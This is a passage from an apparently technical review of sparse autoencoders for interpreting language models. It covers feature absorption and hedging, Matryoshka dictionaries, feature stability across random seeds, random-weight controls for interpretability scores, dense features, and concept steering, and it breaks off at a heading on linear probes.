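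The L0 estimate of around 200 is less certain than the result from the artificial setting. For one Gemma layer, the similarity stayed near its minimum over a wide range, so the check is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. In the first-letter study, the cleanest single features appeared at lower values, with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, and the best value also differed by letter. A single L0 for the whole dictionary may be too high for some features and too low for others, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect from their results at an L0 of 750.

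### What the two faults mean for the expansion factor

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on a general feature | It is silent on some of its cases | It contains traces of other concepts |
| Part of the training loss that rewards it | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Concepts at risk | A general concept and its special cases | Any concepts that are correlated |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Usually worse | Better |

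Widening a dictionary reduces hedging by giving more concepts their own features, but it also adds specific features that can absorb general ones. In Gemma 2 2B, absorption was already present at 7 times the width of the residual stream and hedging was still present at 28 times, so these results don't identify a width at which both disappear. Even a much wider dictionary can be expected to show some hedging, since the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked features for many things the model had learned.

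A sparsity penalty can also push the other way, toward dropping the specific features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this case, as when apple, banana and pear collapse into one direction for fruit. Suppose k related concepts are active at once, and each differs from the shared direction by a component of size α. With a penalty of λ per active feature, separate features cost λk, while the shared one costs λ plus an error of α²k. The shared direction is cheaper when

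λ > α²k / (k − 1)

In artificial data, the switch came within 15% of this prediction in all 30 settings tested. When only one child is active, as with "short", the formula never predicts dropping it, so the two kinds of absorption need separate explanations.

### Nested dictionaries

Instead of looking for one good size, Bussmann and colleagues train several at once. Their Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, orders its features and requires the first 2,048 to reconstruct the activation without the rest. The first 6,144 must do the same, then the first 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors:

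‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

Here x̂₂₀₄₈ is the reconstruction from the first 2,048 features, and so on. If "starts with S" is among those features and a feature for "short" is not, the loss now increases when "starts with S" fails to fire on "short", because the smallest reconstruction would be missing the first letter.

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK dictionary of the same size. It needed one feature per letter on average, while the BatchTopK dictionary needed three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 had both a feature for "Lily"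 and a general female-words feature that still fired on the name.

The direct drawbacks were modest. The Matryoshka dictionary explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Its automated interpretability scores were about the same as BatchTopK's.

A less visible drawback is hedging. The innermost dictionary has 2,048 features for a stream 2,304 numbers wide, so it isn't overcomplete. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that nested training reduces absorption somewhat but increases hedging. In the encoder, absorption gives the parent feature a negative weight on the child and hedging gives it a positive one, so features can be impure even when the absorption rate is low. They tried giving each inner dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so that the smallest of five counted about a third as much as the largest. This improved several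 scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka training, but they do not expect one set of weights to balance the two faults for every feature.

Some of the other evidence for Matryoshka dictionaries has since weakened. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the test that removes gender from a profession classifier and a related test of how well features isolate a concept. Bussmann and colleagues had reported large gains on both. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made them worse. Chanin concludes that nobody should use either test to judge autoencoders. This weakens the earlier finding that Matryoshka dictionaries improve with size on the gender test. The audit did not cover the absorption measure, so the fall in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 is better evidence.

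Results on artificial data depend on whether the concepts form hierarchies. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features, about two-thirds of them arranged in trees of parents and children. Matryoshka recovered the features best of the five designs they trained, even though it reconstructed the activations poorly, but no design recovered them all. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, the features occurred independently, so there were no parents for nested training to protect, and Matryoshka was one of the three designs that recovered very few of the true features.

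## Dictionaries trained from different random seeds

If features are the units the model itself uses, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should learn the same ones. The 2023 comparison could not test this cleanly because its two dictionaries came from different transformers. Later studies keep the transformer and the text fixed and change only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights.

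### Two runs on the same activations

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the output of one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both.

The features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so feature 17 in one may correspond to feature 9,000 in the other. The researchers used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize the average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features passed. The similarities fell into two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated pairs, so the result probably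 doesn't depend much on the exact cutoff.

With seven more seeds, the share of features that appeared in only one dictionary fell to about 35%. It fell slowly, and the best-fitting curve leveled off above zero.

Many of these "orphan" features were easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted where it fires with 86.5% accuracy. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. Someone with only the second dictionary could easily miss the citation feature. On average, though, features found in more runs had better descriptions.

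Dictionaries of 131,072 features trained from different random seeds on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

### How often a feature comes back

A comparison of two runs shows only whether a feature matched once. To estimate how likely each feature is to reappear, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2, which is 768 numbers wide. Each dictionary had 16,384 features, about 21 times the width, with 64 active per token. For each feature in one dictionary, they calculated

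reappearance rate = (number of other dictionaries with a match) / 95

A match is any feature whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original. Two features may have the same match, but requiring one-to-one pairs gave nearly identical results.

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The researchers called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About half of the features were stable (45% in one of the paper's comparisons and 52% in another), and 8% to 10% were unstable. These groups form separate peaks, but at least a third of the dictionary falls between them. For the overall mean to be 75%, those features must reappear in roughly 60% to 65% of runs on average.

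To measure what each group contributes, the researchers masked randomly selected features by setting them to zero. They masked four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%) and tend to fire less strongly. They measured the explained variance of the reconstruction, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when the reconstruction replaced its activations. Masking the unstable features had little effect on either measure, while masking a quarter as many stable features did much more damage.

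Stable features therefore account for most of the dictionary's contribution to reconstruction and prediction, so the dependence on seeds is less serious for anyone who needs only a faithful reconstruction. However, a feature that fires once in a million tokens hardly affects an average over ordinary text, so this result is less reassuring for someone looking for a rare concept.

Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the features and kept the descriptions that predicted activations reasonably well. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% of the unstable descriptions and 32.0% of the stable ones. A typical unstable feature fires on words that begin with "wr", and a typical stable one fires on the phrase "no longer".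 Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

A description that mentions a substring is still not a reliable sign of instability. The comparison included 1,020 unstable features and 6,547 stable ones, so the word appears in about 400 unstable descriptions and 740 stable ones.

### The same plane with different axes

When a feature does not reappear in a new dictionary, that dictionary may lack that part of the activation space, or may cover it with different directions. The second case would arise if one run learned the three directions from the earlier plane example, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learned three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, with no more than two features active. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so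 none of the features match. If the activations fill the plane evenly, both sets have the same average penalty, and only the starting weights determine which one a run learns.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of one run effectively occupied about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. The main directions of the region occupied by the unstable features also accounted for most of the unstable features in other runs. However, this region has far more dimensions than a plane, and some overlap is inevitable because any two 450-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space share at least 132 dimensions. Better evidence comes from a simple classifier trained to recognize one run's unstable features from their directions, which worked almost as well on other runs as on the run used to train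 it.

They also reproduced the effect in artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The 80 features outside the plane reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 inside it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The dictionaries still recovered the plane fairly consistently. These 20 features were real, so instability does not prove that a region has no true features. The researchers could partly recover them by subtracting the other features from the activations and clustering what was left, but this required knowing how many there were. They do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

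Bhalla and colleagues make a related argument about concepts that form curved shapes. Such a shape can have several equally good sets of axes or divisions into small patches, so dictionaries from different seeds can differ without any of them being wrong. Their experiments compared autoencoder designs rather than seeds. TopK dictionaries separated the days of the week by angle, while those with an L1 penalty separated them along straight boundaries, so training choices affect how a dictionary divides a shape. But many of GPT-2's unstable features concern fragments of words rather than continuous concepts such as temperature or color, so curved concepts may explain only part of the instability.

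### Dictionary size and design

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues tested three dictionary sizes on several layers and found no single trend. The table gives the percentages of stable and unstable features for four of these layers.

| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
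|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% stable, 22% unstable | 36% stable, 16% unstable | 39% stable, 9% unstable |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 45% stable, 8% unstable | 44% stable, 7% unstable | 43% stable, 5% unstable |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% stable, 6% unstable | 57% stable, 10% unstable | 32% stable, 47% unstable |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68% stable, 0.5% unstable | 63% stable, 0.8% unstable | 51% stable, 2% unstable |

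Larger dictionaries were more stable for GPT-2's layer 4 but less stable for Gemma's layer 18. Nearly half of the features in the largest Pythia dictionary were unstable. Some of the declines may have occurred because the larger dictionaries were undertrained.

Extra dictionary entries can reduce agreement between runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, generated data from 80 true features and trained dictionaries with 160 entries. The entries that best matched the true features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with them, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77. With spare entries, several can resemble the same true feature, and different runs learn different ones. Dictionaries that were too small also agreed poorly, with a similarity of 0.60 between runs for 80 entries and 800 true features.

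Stability also depends on the autoencoder's design. In GPT-2, a ReLU dictionary with an L1 penalty and about 62 active features per token had 81% stable features and fewer than 1% unstable. A TopK dictionary with 64 active features had 52% stable and 10% unstable, but it reconstructed the activations better, explaining 89% of the variance compared with 83% for the ReLU dictionary. Allowing more active features made TopK less stable. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between seeds with an L1 penalty than with TopK.

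Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M, where TopK dictionaries were among the most consistent. Their L1 dictionaries contained many features that rarely fired, which matched poorly across runs and lowered the average. The studies may therefore disagree partly because they differed in how well they avoided such features.

### More training data

Rare features have few training examples, so more data might make them reproducible. In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, matched features that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens averaged a similarity of 0.51, while the most frequent averaged 0.96.

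Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the same definition of a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose. For Gemma 2 2B, the share of features in common with the reference was:

| Design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
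|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 28% | 41% | 47% |

Dictionaries trained on only 5 million activations preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well with much less data than its individual features need to stabilize.

This experiment varied the amount of data, not the seed. In two of the researchers' three example pairs, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely by chance, so the runs may have had the same starting weights, which would make agreement more likely. The study did not compare two dictionaries that were both trained on 500 million activations, so it does not show how much two fully trained runs would agree.

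Gerasimov and colleagues varied the seed and trained on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first, then leveled off at about 8%, while the share of stable features was still growing slowly at 10 billion. More data helped, but in this setting it did not remove the instability. This is compatible with a theoretical result from Ghosh and colleagues, who prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features if, among other conditions, the training objective has only one best set of features. If several sets are equally good, as in the plane, no amount of data will determine which one the dictionary learns.

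### Why the figures are not on one scale

The median correlation of 0.72 from the 2023 comparison, the 42% from Paulo and Belrose, and the 0.75 from Gerasimov and colleagues measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

| Comparison | What differed between runs | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 match | The transformer and the autoencoder | Median correlation between activations | 0.72 |
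| Paulo and Belrose | The autoencoder's seed | Share of features with similar encoder rows and decoder directions | 42% (Pythia-160M), 30% (Llama 3 8B) |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | The autoencoder's seed | Average share of other runs with a similar decoder direction | 0.75 |
| Song and colleagues | The autoencoder's seed | Average similarity of matched decoder directions | 0.80 |

Two transformers with different starting weights use their neurons differently, so the 2023 researchers could not compare directions and compared activations instead. Changing the transformer added another source of disagreement. The researchers used ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty, which was the more stable design in two of the three later studies.

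An average similarity does not determine the share of features that match. If every pair of features had a cosine similarity of 0.69, the average would be 0.69, but no feature would pass a cutoff of 0.7.

The 42% and the 0.75 are easier to compare, because a mean reappearance rate is also the average share of one dictionary's features that another contains. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter test, which included the encoder. They also used a different model, a dictionary twice as large, and an MLP layer instead of the residual stream. It is unclear how much each difference contributes to the gap.

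Two dictionaries can have similar directions but activate different features on the same token. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries with 4,096 features on Pythia-160M. The matched directions had an average similarity of 0.81, but on a given token, the features active in both runs made up only 40% of those active in either. With 40 features active in each run, about 23 were shared. The two encoders may learn different reconstructions that are almost equally good. When Nelson and colleagues allowed negative feature strengths, the overlap rose to 63%, but reconstruction was slightly worse.

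### Stability as a criterion

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely report how consistent their dictionaries are across training runs. If the features change each time, researchers have to reinterpret them, and others cannot replicate findings that depend on them. Nelson and colleagues call reproducibility a "bare minimum" for uses such as monitoring a model.

Some evidence suggests that the criterion identifies meaningful matches. Song and colleagues had a language model rate how similar the descriptions of matched features were, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found very few stable features in dictionaries trained on a GPT-2 with random weights.

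Training several dictionaries lets researchers keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, built a new dictionary from the 16,384 most stable features and trained it briefly. The new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, and its average interpretability score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, but it did slightly worse on two tests of removing specific concepts. During the extra training, some features drifted toward less reproducible directions, which suggests those directions help with reconstruction.

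Finding a feature in every run still does not show that it is one of the model's units, because all the runs use the same training objective and can produce the same error. Absorption, for example, lowers the loss regardless of the starting weights. A "starts with S" feature that does not activate on "short" could therefore reappear in every dictionary and count as stable.

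## Interpretability scores tested against random controls

A dictionary may pick up structure in the text itself, even if the language model has learned nothing. For example, words recur and computer code looks different from prose, and a feature that follows either pattern can have a clear description. Researchers therefore replace some or all of the trained parameters with random numbers and repeat the procedure to find out how much of a high interpretability score is due to what the model has learned.

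### Shuffled weights in the one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues ran such a control in 2023. They randomly shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their trained one-layer transformer, then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled transformer's activations.

Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of a familiar kind of text, such as code or LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the researchers could not find descriptions of these features that made much sense. They concluded that training had given the transformer's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would produce.

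That conclusion rests on people reading the features, whereas the median automated score favored the shuffled transformer. This can happen because the automated score measures how well a language model predicts a feature's activations from a description. If a feature fires only on "span", the description "the word *span*" lets the model predict its activations almost perfectly. A feature for the language of contract law is more interesting but harder to predict.

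### Good scores from untrained models

The same problem appears in much larger models, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with every weight matrix redrawn at random, keeping the mean and spread of the trained weights
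- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place (the embeddings turn each token into a vector and back)
- the trained model with a fresh random vector for every occurrence of every token, so that no word had a consistent representation

The autoencoders were TopK models trained on the residual stream, with 64 times as many features as the stream has dimensions and 32 features active per token. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were ones where the feature fires.

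In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. Only the version with inconsistent token vectors scored close to chance. The pattern stayed the same in two models when the researchers trained on ten times as much text, and in another model when they varied the expansion factor from 16 to 128.

The near-chance result suggests where the good scores come from. The residual stream starts as the token's own vector, and each layer only adds to it. As long as a token always has the same vector, a feature can pick it out, even if every layer is random. Random layers need not destroy the structure of their input either. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of strengths, mostly zero, and the columns of D are directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

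Wx = (WD)z

The strengths stay the same and only the directions change, so researchers can still train a dictionary to look for the new directions. In experiments on artificial data, Heap and colleagues found signs that a random network with a ReLU may even make its inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in a transformer.

The features from the random models are often simple. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one fires on the token "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, equipment for practicing medical tasks or running shoes. In a randomized version, another fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. A description that only named the token would predict well when either feature fires. But neither feature stands for one concept, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a feature is monosemantic. Zhang and Wang point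 out that a feature for five unrelated concepts can also score well if its description lists all five.

To look for a difference that the scores had missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. They used the entropy,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on the first token, and so on. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it stayed lower, and the features with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens for a reason the description captured. Entropy alone is not a measure of quality, though, because the version with inconsistent token vectors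 also had high entropy.

Heap and colleagues point to model size to explain why their result differs from the 2023 control. Randomized versions of the smallest Pythia model scored relatively low, and the gap between randomized and trained models narrowed at larger sizes. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the shuffled one-layer transformer already beat the trained one on the median automated score. The two studies mainly differ in what they compared. People reading the 2023 features gave little credit for a feature that fires on "span", but such a feature counts fully toward an average of automated scores. Both studies nevertheless found simple token features in random transformers and more complex ones in trained transformers.

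Stability may separate the two cases better than interpretability does, given how few features recurred in Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries for a random GPT-2.

### Accurate reconstructions from the wrong features

Reconstruction scores can be misleading too. On the artificial data from Korznikov and colleagues described earlier, autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 43% of the true features with TopK and 7% to 9% with the other three designs. The recovered features were mostly common ones.

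The frequencies explain part of this gap. The most common features were present in about one input in 16, and the rarest in about one in 316,000. With the distribution the researchers used, the most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. TopK could therefore miss most of the features and still capture almost all of those present in a typical input. The frequency rule for Claude 3 Sonnet describes a similar bias toward common concepts.

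Frequency cannot be the whole explanation. In a second version of the experiment, every feature was equally common, appearing in one input in 160. TopK then recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none, though they still explained about 67% of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for three of the 3,200 features. With thousands of directions in a 100-dimensional space, an autoencoder can often find about 20 that add up to nearly the input, even if none of them is a true feature.

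Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations would be harder still, because real features are correlated and these were independent. But the artificial problem is harder in one respect, because its activations have fewer dimensions relative to the number required. For 20 active features out of 3,200, the compressed-sensing formula from earlier, k·log(d/k), gives a required width of about 100 dimensions, which is all the artificial activations have. One of their dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B has 160 active features out of 73,728, for which the formula gives about 980 dimensions, and the model's residual stream has 2,304.

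The ranking of designs also depends on the details of the experiment. Matryoshka did best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests on SynthSAEBench, but when Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on that benchmark with their own settings, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. The figure of 7% to 9% is therefore a poor estimate of how much a dictionary for a real model finds, but it does show that a dictionary can explain most of the variance even when most of its features are wrong.

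### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with ones that were partly random. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with 32 times as many features as dimensions, and three kinds of control:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder trains as usual.
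- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's rows stay random. Training sets only how strong a match must be for a feature to fire, and what the feature then adds to the reconstruction.

The paper's summary reports that the controls' scores nearly match those of trained dictionaries: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature detects a labeled concept, such as positive sentiment. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about something without altering others.

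The editing score comes from the soft-frozen dictionary, and the probing score comes from the frozen decoder. The interpretability score, which the paper's results section gives as 0.88, also appears to come from the soft-frozen dictionary. The table shows the results for BatchTopK dictionaries in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active features per token.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
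|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No control matched the trained dictionary on every measure. The frozen decoder came close on probing but was much worse at reconstruction and editing. The researchers drew its directions to follow the overall pattern of variation in the model's activations, so the directions were not completely arbitrary. When the researchers drew evenly from all possible directions instead, the probing score was 0.67.

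Even the frozen encoder scores 0.64 on the probing test, where guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionary size is enough to explain the gap. The test picks the best of 73,728 features for each concept, and with so many to choose from, some will correlate with the concept by chance.

The editing test has a different weakness, which is that an edit can score well above zero without changing anything. In one example, a successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but keep French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others. An edit that does nothing fails completely at the first and succeeds completely at the second, so it should score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore not much better than doing nothing. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama, even the trained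 dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One control for Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. Because scores in those two layers barely differed between dictionaries, they are weak evidence about how the dictionaries compare.

### How random the soft-frozen dictionary is

The soft-frozen control comes closest to a trained dictionary overall, but calling it "random" is misleading. Each direction can turn about 37 degrees, to a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction. The final direction can be 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with a given concept's direction, and the permitted turn can raise that to about 0.6.

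Smaller turns also make a large difference. Korznikov and colleagues tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lets each direction turn by about 18 degrees. The dictionary then scored 0.68 on editing and explained 69% of the variance. When the same kind of random directions were fully frozen, it scored 0.56 and explained 43%. Allowing turns of up to about 18 degrees thus closed about three-quarters of the gap in editing scores between the fully frozen dictionary and the trained one.

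The researchers instead conclude that the soft-frozen dictionary cannot be finding the true features, because they calculate that the chance of any starting direction lying within reach of a particular true feature is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. They propose that ordinary autoencoders may also achieve most of their performance by slightly adjusting random directions. After 10% of one ordinary training run, most directions were still close to their starting values, but the dictionary already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

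Their calculation rules out an exact match with an arbitrary feature. But a direction with a similarity of 0.6 to a concept can still carry a lot of information about it, so the control is better described as a partly trained dictionary. Its good scores show that the tests do not require accurate directions, which weakens any argument from those scores that a dictionary has found the model's own units.

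The interpretability score depends on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. Both decoder controls let the encoder train freely, so the relevant control is the frozen encoder. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Random firing patterns are therefore much less interpretable than learned ones. Still, 30% is a lot for features whose encoder rows were never trained, so a few convincing examples from a dictionary prove very little.

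Korznikov and colleagues also compared the dictionaries statistically, using three training runs of each. Across both models, trained dictionaries did significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 of editing. So training usually helps, but often by so little that a high score alone doesn't establish much. The researchers describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders. They recommend training all three controls alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each test.

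### Weighting features by their contribution

An average score can also mislead because, as noted earlier, it usually counts every feature equally, however little the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Zhang and Wang measured a feature's contribution on each token as its share of the total activation:

share of feature i = fᵢ / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

A feature's dominance is its share of the total activation, averaged over many tokens. In the median dictionary, the ten features that fired most often held 7.8% of the total activation, and in some dictionaries they held over 30%. If all 4,096 features in a dictionary contributed equally, ten of them would hold about 0.24%.

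To reflect this imbalance, each feature's interpretability score can count in proportion to its dominance. Suppose a researcher samples three features with these values:

| Feature | Dominance | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| B | 1% | 0.125 | 0.8 |
| C | 1% | 0.125 | 0.8 |

The ordinary average is (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.67. The weighted average is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.8, which is 0.5. The weighted average is more relevant for explaining the bulk of the model's activity, because feature A accounts for most of it.

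In real dictionaries the difference is usually smaller. On the ranking test described earlier, the most dominant quarter of features scored only 2.3 percentage points below the rest. Even if that quarter received all the weight, the average would fall by less than two points, unless the few most dominant features were much worse than the rest of their quarter. The gap was wider for some designs, such as BatchTopK, where the most dominant quarter scored 61.5% and the least dominant 69.9%. Gated and JumpReLU dictionaries showed no significant gap, though Zhang and Wang suspect these dictionaries had too many active features for dominance to mean much.

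The effect is small but does not seem to be an artifact of the scoring. It persisted when the researchers compared features that fire equally often and when they allowed longer descriptions. They also trained 105 autoencoders on artificial data with 128 known concepts, which removed the need for a language model to judge the features. In 71 of the 105 autoencoders, the dominant features were significantly less closely tied to a single concept.

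Dominant features are also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of features whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median dictionary, features in the most dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average active feature.

Two features with similar directions can fire on different text. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In one sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. When the researchers added either direction to the model's activations on a set of test prompts, it usually raised the score of the same next token. They call this feature sharding. Someone who studied only one of the features would connect their shared effect on the output with "the" or with possessives, though it is specific to neither.

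All of these features received short descriptions based on the passages where they fired most strongly. This method works well for features that respond to a kind of word or subject, but less well for those that track something else, as many of the most frequently active features appear to do.

### Dense features that have a function

Many dictionaries contain dense features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of them reflect something real in the model, although they look like failures of training because they are not sparse and are often hard to describe.

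The researchers removed the part of the activation space occupied by the dense features of one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. If training itself produced dense features, new ones should have appeared, but almost none did. When the researchers instead removed the space occupied by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features still formed.

Dense features also tend to come in pairs with opposite directions, probably because feature strengths can't be negative and a dictionary therefore needs two entries to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Each pair then represents a single quantity that is almost always relevant, which is why its features fire so often.

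Some of these quantities are easy to identify from a token's position or from a feature's effect on the output. Sun and colleagues found dense features in early layers that track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. In layers near the output, they found features for letters. One fires on 16% of tokens, and of the 100 tokens whose scores it affects most, 98 begin with R. Its effect on the output is clear even though the words it fires on may have little in common.

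Another pair of features affects how confident the model is. These features lie mostly along directions that have almost no direct effect on which token comes next. But the model rescales the activation according to its overall size before computing token scores, so a larger value along one of these directions shrinks everything else. For example, if two candidate tokens have scores of 4 and 2, the first gets a probability of 88%. If rescaling halves both scores, that probability falls to 73%. When Sun and colleagues removed one feature of the pair, the uncertainty of the model's predictions changed, but it changed much less when they held the rescaling fixed. This function is hard to infer from the tokens on which the feature fires.

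The most difficult case for monosemanticity is a group of dense features in the middle layers whose meaning seems to change from one document to another. One pair separated facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers amplified one feature or the other while the model continued a text, then had a language model judge which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For this pair, the judge was undecided about 4% of the time when the examples came from the same text, but 71% of the time when they came from other texts.

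Sun and colleagues suggest that such features track whichever topic is currently active, though they can't rule out a general meaning too abstract to recognize. If this is right, the features have a clear role within each document, but a description that names one fixed subject could not predict when they will fire in the next document.

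## Features used to detect and change concepts

If a feature corresponded exactly to a concept, its activation would indicate when the concept was present, and turning it up or down would change only that concept. Clamping the features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for code errors changed Claude 3 Sonnet's output in the expected way. But other methods can find a direction for a concept with less compute, so training a dictionary is worthwhile only if it does something they can't.

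### Directions from a few examples

In a few preliminary case studies, Templeton and colleagues compared features with directions computed from the same examples. For each feature, they took the examples with and without the concept that they had used to find it, and subtracted the model's activations on one set from those on the other. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the text that activated them most, and most of the directions also failed to steer the model as intended, even where the feature had worked.

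Using so few examples put the simpler method at a disadvantage. The difference between two texts reflects everything that distinguishes them, including length and style. If these other differences vary independently between pairs, averaging over n pairs shrinks them by a factor of about √n, so 100 pairs would leave a tenth as much noise as one. Templeton and colleagues limited their conclusion to cases with few examples and left open whether features have an advantage in practice. They also noted that a dictionary only has to be trained once, while the simpler method may need a new dataset for each concept.

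### Linear probes

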